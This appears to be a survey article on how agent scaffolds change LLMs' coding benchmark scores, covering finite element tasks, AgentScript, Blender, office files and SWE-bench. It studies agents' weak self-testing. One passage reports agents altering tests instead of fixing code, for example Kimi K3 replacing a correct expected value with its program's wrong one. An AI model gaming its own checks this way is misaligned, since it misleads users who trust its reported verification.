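GPT-5.6 Luna's loss has a different cause. In direct output, it solved the three-dimensional dynamics task with helpers in all five attempts. In OpenHands, it finished and submitted all five times, but every submission was wrong.

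The two scaffolds differ in their prompts, tools and submission rules, and only OpenHands keeps files between steps, so Hamdi and colleagues do not attribute the difference in scores to any one feature. Agent runs also differ from direct output in more than access to tools. SimpleAgent's prompt includes instructions to write and run tests, and both scaffolds limit each model call to 30,000 output tokens, compared with 128,000 for Claude Opus 5 in direct output. An agent's gain over direct output therefore reflects the combined effect of feedback, instructions, extra attempts and shorter individual responses.

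Only OpenHands had internet access, and agents used the browser in 30 of its 510 trials. Some agents downloaded material from a public repository that held the 33 easier tasks from Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, along with reference solutions. Those solutions do not answer the 17 new tasks, but an agent could have reused parts of them. The downloads did not put OpenHands ahead of SimpleAgent, which scored higher overall, but they may have raised the scores of particular models. Rescoring the results without the 30 browser trials would show how much the downloads mattered.

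### One success in three, or three out of three

Pass@3 suits an engineer who can check several programs against a trusted answer, while pass^3 better suits someone who runs an agent once and uses the result.

| Model | Pass@3: direct | SimpleAgent | OpenHands | Pass^3: direct | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.6% | 96.5% | 91.2% | 65.9% | 77.1% | 78.8% |
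| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.1% | 85.3% | 88.2% | 52.4% | 64.1% | 72.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 81.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 42.9% | 57.1% | 30.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.2% | 78.2% | 71.2% | 42.9% | 41.2% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 70.6% | 80.6% | 76.5% | 38.8% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.4% | 80.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% | 53.5% | 27.1% |

SimpleAgent raised pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once in three tries) for all six models, but it raised pass^3 (the share solved in all three) for only four. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass@3 rose by ten points while its pass^3 fell slightly. Even Claude Opus 5, which solved almost every task at least once, solved only 77% of them in all three tries.

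These figures are also a rough test of whether agents do better merely because they get more attempts. For five of the six models, direct-output pass@3 is higher than SimpleAgent's pass@1 (90.6% against 85.9% for Claude Opus 5, for example), so three direct responses would beat one agent run if the correct program could always be identified. DeepSeek is the exception. It solved only nine of the 17 tasks (53%) at least once in five direct-output trials, but its SimpleAgent runs succeeded 66% of the time on average. Extra direct attempts cannot easily explain that difference.

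SimpleAgent cost less than OpenHands for all six models. The 85 trials with Claude Opus 5 cost $38.54 in SimpleAgent and $74.15 in OpenHands, or about $0.53 and $1.03 per correct program. The model's pass^3 was 1.7 points higher in OpenHands, but its pass@3 was 5.3 points lower. The extra cost is easier to justify for GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored higher on both measures in OpenHands.

### Why wrong code passed the agents' own tests

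The agents submitted 249 wrong programs, 146 in SimpleAgent and 103 in OpenHands. In every case the agent had checked its work in some way. Hamdi and colleagues had three language models read the record of each run and classify the faults in the checking. A fourth model decided the 145 cases on which the three disagreed. One run could have several faults.

The most common fault, in 73.1% of the runs, was testing too few kinds of input. GPT-5.6 Sol tested its three-dimensional dynamics program only on a cube aligned with the axes, and the program failed when the grader used a distorted shape. In 70.3% of the runs, the model relied on checks that a wrong program can also pass. For example, GLM-5.2 treated the symmetry of its stiffness matrix as evidence that the matrix was correct, but a matrix with every entry twice the correct value would also be symmetric.

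In 28.5% of the runs, the program and its tests contained the same mistake. Kimi K3 misunderstood a material parameter and used that misunderstanding in both its code and its expected results. The tests passed, but the program failed four of the grader's five checks. Execution feedback cannot correct this kind of misunderstanding, because the agent compares its output with an answer that is wrong in the same way.

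The remaining faults were less frequent. In 12.0% of the runs, the agent adjusted the test, or its reading of the result, instead of fixing the program. In one of these runs, Kimi K3 calculated the correct stress, but when its program gave a different value, it replaced the correct value with one that matched the program. In 4.4%, the test was too lenient. GPT-5.6 Luna once allowed an error larger than the displacement it was measuring, so a program that returned zero would have passed. In 6.0%, the agent changed the program after testing and submitted the untested version. All but one of these 15 cases happened in SimpleAgent, which does not require the submitted code to be the code that ran.

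These percentages describe failed runs only. Successful agents may have tested just as narrowly and happened to write correct code, in which case narrow testing would explain little about why the others failed. The judging models also saw the grader's results, and knowing where a program broke makes a missing test easier to spot.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) include successful runs as well in their study of command-line tasks, *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* They found the point in each run where one of ten agents first had a complete solution, and graded the solution at that point. The agents then checked their work in 99.5% of cases. When a check reported an error, there really was one 93% of the time, but the checks missed 39% of the wrong solutions. A solution that passed its agent's checks was correct only 52% of the time, so a pass is poor evidence that the work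 is finished. Agents also repaired only about half of the errors they found. Even so, continuing to work after the first complete solution raised accuracy by 25 points on average, so the checking and revision seem well worth doing.

*FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that passing self-tests were even weaker evidence of correct code when agents extended a software feature in several stages. Of the stages that ended with a passing self-test, 52.7% passed the hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% for all stages. Much of this weakness comes from agents building on their own earlier mistakes. When the previous stage was correct, about 71% of stages with passing self-tests were correct too. That figure is a better guide to the finite element tasks, where agents start afresh. Wang and colleagues also examined 60 stages in which the code was wrong although the agent's tests addressed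 every requirement and passed, which can happen when a test expects the wrong answer. In 34 of them, the instructions explicitly stated the first result that the code got wrong.

*VerifierBench* (2026) describes a related habit in agents that write grading programs, which it calls confirmatory self-testing. The agents tested their graders on solutions the graders already accepted, and never on valid solutions that an unjustified rule would reject, so more tests of the same sort would not have revealed the fault. Asking for more tests may not help much with ordinary bug fixing either. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) told four models to write either more or fewer test files than usual on SWE-bench Verified, and the number of solved tasks changed by at most 13 out of 500. The agents followed the instruction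 only some of the time and could still check their code in other ways, so this is evidence about writing test files, not about testing in general.

Models can write better tests when prompted for them than they do as agents. In a separate part of their study, Hamdi and colleagues asked all 15 models to write tests in a single response, and counted a test as successful if it accepted the reference program and rejected a set of faulty ones. GPT-5.6 Luna came third with 74.3%. Yet as an agent it submitted 68 of the 249 wrong programs, more than any other model, and had tested too narrowly in 59 of them. This is probably because the test-writing prompt described what each test should check, while Luna had to decide that for itself as an agent.

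### A separate coder and tester

Hamdi and colleagues then tried having a second agent do the testing. The coder writes the function and passes a compiled version to the tester, which cannot read the source code or the coder's conversation. The tester writes tests from the task description, keeps them for later versions, and sends the coder written comments with the names of the failed tests. Only the tester can submit.

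In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program to simulate a rubber-like material and GPT-6 Astra tested it. Fable's first version matched a known solution for uniform stretching almost exactly, but failed seven of Astra's 15 tests, which tried other loads and shapes. A correction reduced the failures to four. Astra then moved every point on the boundary by the same amount, which should move the interior equally, and found an interior point in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 tests Astra had written by then, as well as the grader's tests.

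With Astra as coder and Fable as tester, the pair scored 92.9% pass@1, 97.6% pass@3 and 88.8% pass^3, the highest results in the study, for $65.72. With the roles reversed, pass@1 was 88.2% and pass^3 was 84.7%. In direct output, Astra alone had scored 82.4% pass@1 and Fable 87.1%. The pair with Fable as coder therefore solved only one more trial out of 85 than Fable did alone. The pair with Fable as tester did better even though Fable's success rate at writing tests was 49.9% and Astra's was 82.6%, but the two pairs differ by only four trials.

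These comparisons lack an important control because neither model worked alone in SimpleAgent, so some of the gain may come from being able to run the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) gives better evidence that a second reader finds more faults. It put 46 deliberate faults into three small software services. A verifier that started with a fresh conversation caught more of them than the tests written by the agent that had built the software, though it occasionally got an expected result wrong. A verifier from a different AI company did no better than one from the same company. If that also holds for finite element code, two copies of Astra with separate conversations might do as well as Astra and Fable together. Running that pair alongside a single Astra agent would separate the benefit of a second reader from the benefit of running the code.

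## New languages, 3D models and office files: which errors feedback repairs

The finite element agents could run their code many times but still submitted 249 wrong programs. Running a program exposes only some mistakes, so the benefit of an agent should depend on which mistakes the model makes in direct output. A visible error stops the program or produces a message, as when code doesn't compile or calls a function that doesn't exist. A silent error lets the program finish with a wrong result, as when code for the small HumanEval task adds up the single-digit numbers instead of the odd ones. A test can make a silent error visible, but only if it covers a case the error affects and expects the right answer.

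For tasks with a pass-or-fail grade, the two kinds of error affect different parts of the score:

$$s = r \times q$$

Here $s$ is the share of tasks solved, $r$ is the share of programs that run, and $q$ is the share of running programs that are correct. Repairing visible errors raises $r$, but it raises $s$ only if some of the repaired programs are also free of silent errors. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026) reports an extreme case in which access to a compiler raised a small model's compilation rate by 79.4 points, to 97.4%, but hardly changed the number of correct solutions.

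Even a visible error goes unnoticed if the model never runs its code. In *Can Agentic LLMs Write Task-Based Parallel Code?* (2026), 90 of the 108 programs that an agent compiled at least once were correct, compared with 5 of the 67 that it never compiled. The stronger models also compiled more often, so feedback probably explains only part of this difference.

### A programming language that models have rarely seen

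AgentScript is a language that Salesforce uses to build conversational agents, such as one that tracks a customer's order. Little of it appears in public text, so models' training data probably contains few examples. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) has 100 tasks in this language. In 30 of them the model writes a program from a description, in 40 it repairs a program that doesn't compile, and in 30 it corrects the behaviour of a program that already works. The grader compiles each program and runs it through scripted conversations. The strict measure counts a task only if every check passes, while the partial-credit measure averages the share of checks passed.

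In this language, a model can easily make errors that the compiler doesn't catch. For example, one setting controls whether the agent asks for confirmation before it acts. If the model turns it on for a simple order lookup, the program compiles, but the customer has to give permission before the agent will look up the order.

The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.8. The third column of figures gives $q$ from the formula, which is the strict score divided by the share that compiles.

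| Setting | Compiles | Passes every check | Passes, if it compiles | Partial credit | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct output | 38% | 25% | 66% | 31.3% | 9,900 |
| Agent, no guidance | 64% | 33% | 52% | 46.5% | 835,000 |
| Agent with guidance as documents | 89% | 28% | 31% | 51.5% | 480,000 |
| Agent with guidance as a plugin | 86% | 14% | 16% | 43.6% | 389,000 |
| Agent with rewritten plugin guidance | 98% | 37% | 38% | 61.1% | 440,000 |

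The agent without guidance produced 26 more programs that compiled than direct output did, but only eight more that passed every check. The newly compiling programs probably came from harder tasks, where the first error had hidden others, so the fall in the third column does not mean that feedback made the programs worse. If the two sets of results were independent, the eight-point gain would have a standard error of about 6.4 points, so it could be chance. The 26-point gain in compiling is almost four times its standard error.

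Five of the eight extra passes came from writing new programs, where direct output had solved none of the 30 tasks. An agent can learn some of an unfamiliar language by trying things and reading the compiler's error messages. The small gain on repair tasks is more surprising, because their starting programs contain the sort of errors that a compiler reports. The agent solved only 10 of 40, compared with nine in direct output. A typical repair task has three separate faults, and a program can compile while one of them still affects its behaviour.

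The comparison between the settings is uneven, though, because the agent could run the task's own checks, which also decided its score, and the model in direct output could not. The two settings also use different versions of pass@k. For direct output, the grader runs one program three times and accepts any run that passes every check, whereas for pass@3 in the finite element study, the model wrote three programs. Rerunning the same program still raises its chance of passing, because conversations vary from run to run. A program that behaves correctly half the time has an 87.5% chance of passing at least one of three runs ($1-0.5^3$).

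Agents are scored with k = 1, but *AgentScript-Eval* gives two accounts of which draft counts, the last one or the best of the whole run. Running only the last draft once would put agents at a disadvantage, while counting the best would give them many chances. It is therefore unclear whether the eight-point gain is too large or too small. The agent also used 84 times as many output tokens, and the study has no control for the extra attempts.

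With the rewritten guidance, the agent earned only partial credit on 40 tasks. Access to the checks makes this result more informative, because the agent could see which ones had failed and still couldn't correct the wrong behaviour. A failed conversation shows only that something in the program caused the wrong reply, whereas a compiler message often points to a line of code.

Guidance had a larger effect than moving from direct output to an agent. With a plugin containing instructions, scripts and other tools for writing AgentScript, the agent passed only 14% of tasks. Rewriting the instructions for one of the plugin's 40 skills raised this to 37%. The rewrite cut the main instruction file from 830 lines to 461 and moved the details into smaller files that the model could open when needed. The tools and the total word count of those reference files barely changed.

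This 23-point rise mostly reversed damage from the first plugin. Claude Opus 4.8's scores as an agent ranged from 14% with the first plugin to 37% with the rewritten one, and it scored 33% without any guidance. On the 30 tasks that began with a working program, direct output solved 16, the first plugin four and the rewritten plugin 16. Claude Sonnet 5 gained less from the rewrite, going from 16% to 23%, and did better with plain documents, at 27%.

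### Blender scripts that run and shapes that look wrong

Python scripts can control Blender, a free program for making 3D objects. In *3DCodeBench*, Gao, Shu and colleagues (2026) had models write scripts for 212 kinds of object, from either a text description or a set of images. Across 11 models, an average of 70.2% of scripts ran and produced a shape after one attempt. Retries after errors raised the average to 97.4%.

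About 90% of the failures came from differences between Blender 5.0 and the older versions that the models had learned. For example, a script might set a property that the new version no longer has. Such errors are close to the ideal case for feedback, because Blender's error message names the property and the correction is usually small.

However, many of these scripts recovered without feedback. The first retry was a fresh attempt, made without the old script or its error message. For the nine models with a full breakdown, 1,043 scripts failed at first, and the fresh attempt recovered 549 (53%). Retries with the error message then recovered 393 of the remaining 494 (80%). The second rate is higher, but it reflects up to two attempts per script, on cases that had already failed twice. The messages therefore seem useful, though retries that included them account for only about 42% of all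 recoveries. Among the Claude and GPT models, three quarters of recoveries came from the fresh attempt.

*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) tested the effect of error messages directly. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote programs to answer 30 questions with data from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, and ran through each question three times in every setting. Without retries, 51.1% of answers were correct. With up to two retries, 76.7% were correct, whether or not the model received the error messages. The messages described only technical errors and gave no hints about the right answer. The uncertainty is about 13 points in either direction, so the messages may have had a modest effect.

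A visible error is useful even if the model never receives the message, because it triggers a retry. Silent errors don't, and in Necula's experiment between 21% and 23% of the programs that ran after retries were still wrong, for example because they reported a figure in the wrong unit. Adding a short description of the dataset to the prompt did more to prevent such errors. It cut the number of answers that selected the wrong data from 39 to four out of 90.

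Some apparent silent errors came from the grader. In an earlier version of the experiment, the prompt did not state how to label rankings and units, and the model could not discover the expected labels by running its code. The score with feedback was 53.3% in that version and 76.7% once the prompt specified the labels.

Repeating the whole task may not reveal a silent error either. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. On 19 of the 50, GPT-5 submitted a wrong fix all five times, which would look reliable to anyone who didn't run the tests. Mehta argues that the model repeats the same misunderstanding, because its wrong fixes for a bug resemble one another far more than fixes for different bugs do. That evidence is weak, since correct fixes for one bug should also resemble one another more than fixes for unrelated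 bugs.

Gao and colleagues also tried full product scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex CLI. Across nine pairs of model and product, the average share of scripts that ran rose from 0.716 to 0.995, but the shapes were no better. Their average similarity to the reference shape, where 1 is a perfect match, went from 0.506 to 0.494. These averages cover only scripts that ran, so the agents' average might have been lower because it included harder objects. But similarity still didn't improve when the comparison was limited to objects that a model had produced both ways, falling by 0.003. A part left floating in the air is a silent error, because Blender gives no message about it when the script is run again.

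The instructions told agents to keep working only until the script ran and produced a shape, so the result does not show that they are unable to improve one. In a separate test, models looked at pictures of their own objects and could revise them. This improved similarity slightly when the task came from text, but reduced it for four of five models when the task came from images. Some revisions with lower scores looked better to Gao and colleagues, so part of the problem may be the measure.

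Removing visible errors can change a ranking even if the shapes don't improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best shape similarity in direct output, 0.574, but only 44.8% of its scripts ran. If a failed script counts as zero, its overall score is 0.448 × 0.574 = 0.257, which ranks eighth of nine. In its product scaffold, 98.6% of its scripts ran and similarity fell to 0.543, for an overall score of 0.535. That put it first, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 0.533. On a different measure, which compares pictures of the object with the task, it rose only from ninth to seventh. Direct output mainly measured knowledge of Blender 5.0, so it would have misled a reader interested in how well Gemini 3.5 Flash produces shapes.

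### An office exam turns a tie into a 16-point gap

*Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 200 practical tasks in a Chinese national computing exam. A model writes code to edit a Word, Excel or PowerPoint file, and a grader awards up to 100 points for details such as fonts, formulas and animations. GPT-5.5 scored 68.8% in Codex, 32.6 points more than in direct output. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 53.0% in Claude Code, a gain of 16.4 points. So their direct scores were 36.2% and 36.6%.

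In direct output, Claude was 0.4 points ahead of GPT-5.5, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.82). When both ran as agents, GPT-5.5 was 15.8 points ahead. GPT-5.5 therefore gained 16.2 points more than Claude, which is the combined effect of giving each model a different product.

Nobody can tell from these scores how much of the gap comes from the models, because each ran only in its own maker's product. If GPT-5.5 were run in Claude Code, a score of 53.0%, the same as Claude's, would mean the whole gap comes from the products, while a score of 68.8% would mean it all comes from the models. The actual result could fall between these values or outside them.

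Much of the gain over direct output comes from fewer crashes. The last column below shows the overall score divided by the share of programs that ran, assuming that crashed programs scored zero.

| Model and setting | Programs that run | Score | Score, if the program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct output | 56.8% | 36.2% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 99.0% | 68.8% | 69.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, direct output | 61.5% | 36.6% | 59.5% |
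| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 98.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% |

If the agents had only prevented crashes, and the programs that no longer crashed had scored as well as the others, GPT-5.5 would have reached about 63% and Claude about 58%. GPT-5.5 scored higher than this with Codex, while Claude scored lower with Claude Code. The tasks whose programs had crashed may have been harder than average, which would make both agents' results better than this comparison suggests.

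The types of error also changed. Crashes caused 51.8% of the lost credit for Claude in direct output, but 7.9% for GPT-5.5 in Codex. Wrong details, such as an incorrect colour code or the wrong name for an animation, rose from 29.8% to 89.7% of the loss. These categories are rough, because Lv and colleagues assigned them partly by searching for keywords, and the comparison is between two different models. Even so, one would expect this change when agents repair visible errors first. For example, a model that builds a footer by hand instead of using Word's built-in template loses points but doesn't cause a crash.

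The two setups differed in more than feedback. In direct output, the models received prepared instructions and screenshots and had to use standard Python libraries. The agents received the original exam paper, had up to an hour per task, and could control Microsoft Office. Control of Office probably mattered most in PowerPoint, where GPT-5.5's score rose from 23.2% in direct output to 67.0% as an agent. The Python library for PowerPoint often lacks the animation settings that the exam requires, so some failures in direct output may reflect the library's limits rather than the model's ability.

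GPT-5.5 scored lower in Codex than with direct output on 23 of the 200 tasks, sometimes because a later edit damaged a document that had been correct.

### When a scaffold is overhead

In the office exam, agents lost some tasks but gained far more. In *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability*, Shibaev, Kudrevskaia and colleagues (2026) found that losses outnumbered gains on a simpler task. Models had to write one missing method, a function that belongs to a class, in Django, a large Python project for building websites. In direct output, the prompt included a description of the method and its full file. In the SWE-agent scaffold, the model received the description and the file's location, but had to open the file itself.

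The four models were two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and two SWE-agent-LM models, which other researchers had made by training Qwen2.5-Coder on records of agents fixing bugs.

| Model | Direct output | Scaffold, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 5.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 64.1% | 8.6% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 66.6% | 39.6% |

With a limit of 75 steps instead of 10, SWE-agent-LM-32B reached 63.5%. That is still three points below its score from a single direct response, but with 359 tasks and one attempt at each, the two scores are roughly equal.

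It is possible to calculate how much the scaffold must have cost. Let $b$ be the share of tasks solved in direct output, $v$ the share with a visible error and $w$ the share with a silent one. If the agent repairs fractions $\rho_v$ and $\rho_w$ of the errors but loses a fraction $\lambda$ of the tasks that direct output solved, the change in score is:

$$\Delta B = v\rho_v + w\rho_w - b\lambda$$

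With a limit of ten steps, SWE-agent-LM-32B scored 27 points lower as an agent than the 66.6% it scored when writing code directly. The agent therefore failed on at least 27/66.6, or about 40%, of the methods that the model could write in one response, and on more if it repaired any that the direct output got wrong. With 75 steps, this minimum falls to about 5%, so running out of steps probably caused most of the drop.

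A scaffold is overhead when the prompt already contains what the model needs and there are few visible errors to repair. Half of the Django methods were no more than four lines long, and the agent had to use steps to find text that the direct prompt supplied. A scaffold also lowers scores more for a model that has not learned to use it. Both Qwen models almost completely failed in SWE-agent, although they wrote over half of the methods correctly without it. These are small, older models, and a current one would probably lose much less in ten steps.

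Direct output was also unfair to one of the models. SWE-agent-LM-7B scored 47 points below the model it was trained from in direct output, but 24.5 points above it in the scaffold. Its training had taught it to put answers inside the tags agents use, and the grader often couldn't parse them. The grader could detect this error, but the model had no second attempt to correct the format.

Shibaev and colleagues changed several things at once, including whether the model received the file. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, isolated the effect of running code by removing only that ability from the scaffold. Their agents could still search, read and edit the projects in 200 bug-fixing tasks, but could not run the projects' tests. For Claude Code and Codex, this lowered the share of bugs fixed by an average of 1.25 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.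 Claude Code used 56% to 62% fewer tokens.

The models may have seen some of these public bugs and their fixes in training, which would reduce the need for testing. To address this, Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older open model, but it fixed only about 10% of the bugs in either setting, which left little room for a difference. Another possible reason is that the agents' own checks missed errors. When the two products could run code, 81% to 100% of the fixes that failed the official tests had already passed those checks.

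## SWE-bench: from written patches to agents

When Lin and colleagues stopped agents from running tests, the agents could still search the project and open its files. The first models tested on SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for fixing bugs in existing software, couldn't do either, and wrote one answer from the few files they were given. Since then the top score has risen from 2% to 97%, but evaluators now run the models as agents, and the set of tasks has changed. The rise therefore reflects both better models and changes in how people test them.

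### One bug report, one patch

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a user's bug report or feature request) and the repository (all the project's files) as it stood before the developers dealt with the issue. The model has to produce a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and add. The grader applies the patch and runs hidden tests. At least one test failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and a median of 51 others per task check that existing features still work.

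One issue from Django describes a login function that queries the database even when nobody has supplied a username. The developers fixed this with two lines that return early if the username or password is missing. Those lines are easy to write once you know where they go, but an average repository in SWE-bench has about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests.

No model in 2023 could process that much at once, so Jimenez and colleagues ranked the files with BM25, a standard formula that scores each file by the words it shares with the issue, and put the top files into the prompt. The model then wrote its patch in a single response. Claude 2 initially did best, solving 1.96% of the tasks. In results added later, Claude 3 Opus solved 3.79% and GPT-4 Turbo 1.31%.

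The search was poor. At the prompt length where Claude 2 did best, the prompt included every file the developers had changed in 26% of tasks and none of them in 65%. But better search would still have left most tasks unsolved. Claude 2 solved 4.8% when Jimenez and colleagues supplied the right files, and 5.9% when they cut those files down to the lines around the correct edit.

Many patches also had formatting errors, and only 27% of GPT-4 Turbo's could be applied to the code. Patches that fail to apply produce an error message, so an agent that saw it could try again. But only about 5% of the patches that applied solved the task.

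### Commands built for a model

In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave the same tasks to an agent. They thought a command line designed for people would suit a model badly, so they wrote a small set of commands for the model. For the Django issue, an agent could search for the name of the login function, open the file at the right line, view 100 lines at a time, and replace a few of them. The editor rejects any change that introduces a syntax error. A search with more than 50 results returns only a suggestion to be more specific.

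Yang and colleagues tested the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, in three setups on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 more self-contained tasks. It solved 2.67% with retrieved files, 11.0% as an agent with only a command line, and 18.0% as an agent with the special commands. The move to an agent therefore added about eight points, and the special commands added another seven. The average cost of a solved task rose from $0.13 with retrieved files to $1.67 with the special commands.

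More tools did not always help. GPT-4 Turbo scored 15.7% with no search command but 12.0% with one that displayed results one at a time, as a code editor does. Agents using that command tended to look through every match until they had used up their budget or context window.

The change of setting also reversed the ranking of two models. With retrieved files, Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 Turbo on the full benchmark, 3.79% to 1.31%. In SWE-agent, GPT-4 Turbo led 12.47% to 10.46%, a gap of about twice its standard error. Yang and colleagues had developed SWE-agent's commands with GPT-4 Turbo, which may have given it an advantage. Even so, anyone who used the scores with retrieved files to choose between the two models for this agent would have picked the worse one.

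### A fixed pipeline and forty patches

In *Agentless*, Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked whether fixing bugs requires an agent. In their fixed pipeline, the model wrote 40 patches for each issue, 10 for each of four guesses about where to edit. The pipeline then ran the project's existing tests and a test the model had written to reproduce the bug, dropped the patches that did worse, and chose among the rest by majority vote. The pipeline never gave the model the test results or let it revise its patches.

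With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32.0% of SWE-bench Lite at $0.70 per task, while SWE-agent had solved 18.3% at $2.53 with the same model. The number of attempts also differed, since Agentless picked one of 40 patches and SWE-agent submitted the only one it produced. MentatBot, a closed-source agent that also used GPT-4o, had scored higher than both at 38.0%, so the model's score on these 300 tasks varied by nearly 20 points depending on the scaffold.

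The selection step worked even though many of the generated tests were bad. The model wrote a test that reproduced the bug for 213 of the 300 tasks, but the developers' own fixes passed only 94 of those tests. Xia and colleagues limited the effect of bad tests by running the existing tests first and ignoring the new test when no patch passed it.

### Most of a project in one prompt

By 2025, some models could read one or two million tokens at a time. In *Putting It All into Context*, Jiang, Ruan and colleagues (2025) used this capacity to return mostly to direct output, putting as much of the repository as possible into the prompt and asking for a patch. They tested this on SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI had released in 2024 after engineers screened the original tasks for unclear issues and unfair tests.

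The whole repository fit into a two-million-token prompt in only 21% of the tasks. Removing comments, tests and files in other languages raised this to 85%. For the rest, the model first ranked the files based on their names, and Jiang and colleagues left out the lowest-ranked ones. The right files were still in the prompt for 98.8% of tasks. In the previous setting, a person or a formula had to choose a handful of files for the model. Here the model did nearly all of the choosing within its own response.

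| Model | OpenHands agent | Agentless | Project in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.8% | 32.0% | 38.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 47.8% | 50.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.0% | 45.2% | not tested |

For the last column, Jiang and colleagues generated eight patches per task and selected one with tests and a vote, as Agentless does, so the results aren't pure direct output. Without test-based selection, Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 32% of a sample of 100 tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 51%. The method cost $2.60 per task, compared with $0.87 for the agent and $0.25 for Agentless.

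The agent was by far the worst choice for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it scored 13 points higher than Agentless. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly tied in Agentless, while Claude led by almost 12 points in the OpenHands agent. Jiang and colleagues took the agent results for these two models from other reports, so other settings may have differed. Still, a gap of this size suggests that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much better than Gemini 2.5 Pro at working as an agent, an ability that the Agentless pipeline did not test.

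The table also omits a fix to Agentless, which had been written for other models. When Jiang and colleagues first ran it with Gemini 1.5 Pro, it solved only 11.0% because it kept failing to parse the model's answers. Fixing the parsing raised the score to 32.0%. From the first score alone, a reader would have concluded that the model was very bad at fixing bugs.

### Back to a command line

As companies began to train models for agentic coding, the special commands became less necessary. In 2025, the SWE-agent team released mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 65% of SWE-bench Verified with it, compared with the 70% Anthropic had reported using its own unpublished scaffold. According to the project's own description, *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, Gemini 3 Pro later reached 74%.

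SWE-bench now has a separate leaderboard for this scaffold. Its developers explain that they created the benchmark mainly to evaluate models, but that the top entries had become a mixture of simple loops, retrieval systems and systems that make several attempts and review them.

In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimate that a good scaffold can raise a model's score by up to 20%. The gap is larger in one of their own examples, where DeepSeek R1-0528 scored 33% with the tools they used, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with Agentless. *The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) supports the lower figure for agents, reporting 30.3% for the same model in mini-SWE-agent on 100 tasks. Brand and Denain noticed that some models often failed tasks because they didn't call the tools correctly, regardless of what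 they knew about the bug.

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moves newer models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, and calls the scaffold the biggest single influence on the result. These are the largest differences found, not typical ones. Epoch AI refers readers to the review by Brand and Denain for details, but that review predates both models, so it can't show which scaffolds produced the gaps.

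Epoch AI adds that weaker models are affected most. The two Gemini models fit this pattern. Across the three settings in the table above, the older model's scores varied by 19 points and the newer model's by four. Starace, however, found that the strongest model gained most from structured scaffolds on hard assistant tasks. Effects of this size support Epoch AI's advice to compare models in one standard scaffold and keep the leading products for testing the frontier.

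Products such as Codex and Claude Code don't always get the highest scores, however. On the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by Vals AI, an independent testing company, GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, a difference small enough to be chance. The products did less work, with Codex costing about half as much per task as mini-SWE-agent and Claude Code about a third as much. Users may well prefer an agent that scores a few points lower but finishes in two minutes instead of nine.

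### Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro is a harder successor from the company Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages, and the reference fixes average 107 lines across four files. People often cite Claude Opus 4.5's scores on it as proof that the scaffold matters, usually by comparing 45.9% in a standard scaffold with a higher score in a product. The higher scores differ from one another and come from different sources.

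The 45.9% comes from the benchmark's own leaderboard, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, where the model ran in SWE-agent with up to 250 turns. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) gives scores for three products. Joobandi works for Augment Code, which sells Auggie and ran all three products itself. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, tested the model in Terminus-2, a scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Its write-up, *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, also quotes Anthropic's own figure.

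| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.9% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Code | 49.8% | Augment Code (Joobandi) |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Augment Code (Joobandi) |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Augment Code (Joobandi) |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| Anthropic's setup | 51.6% | Anthropic, quoted by CAIS |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | uncertain |

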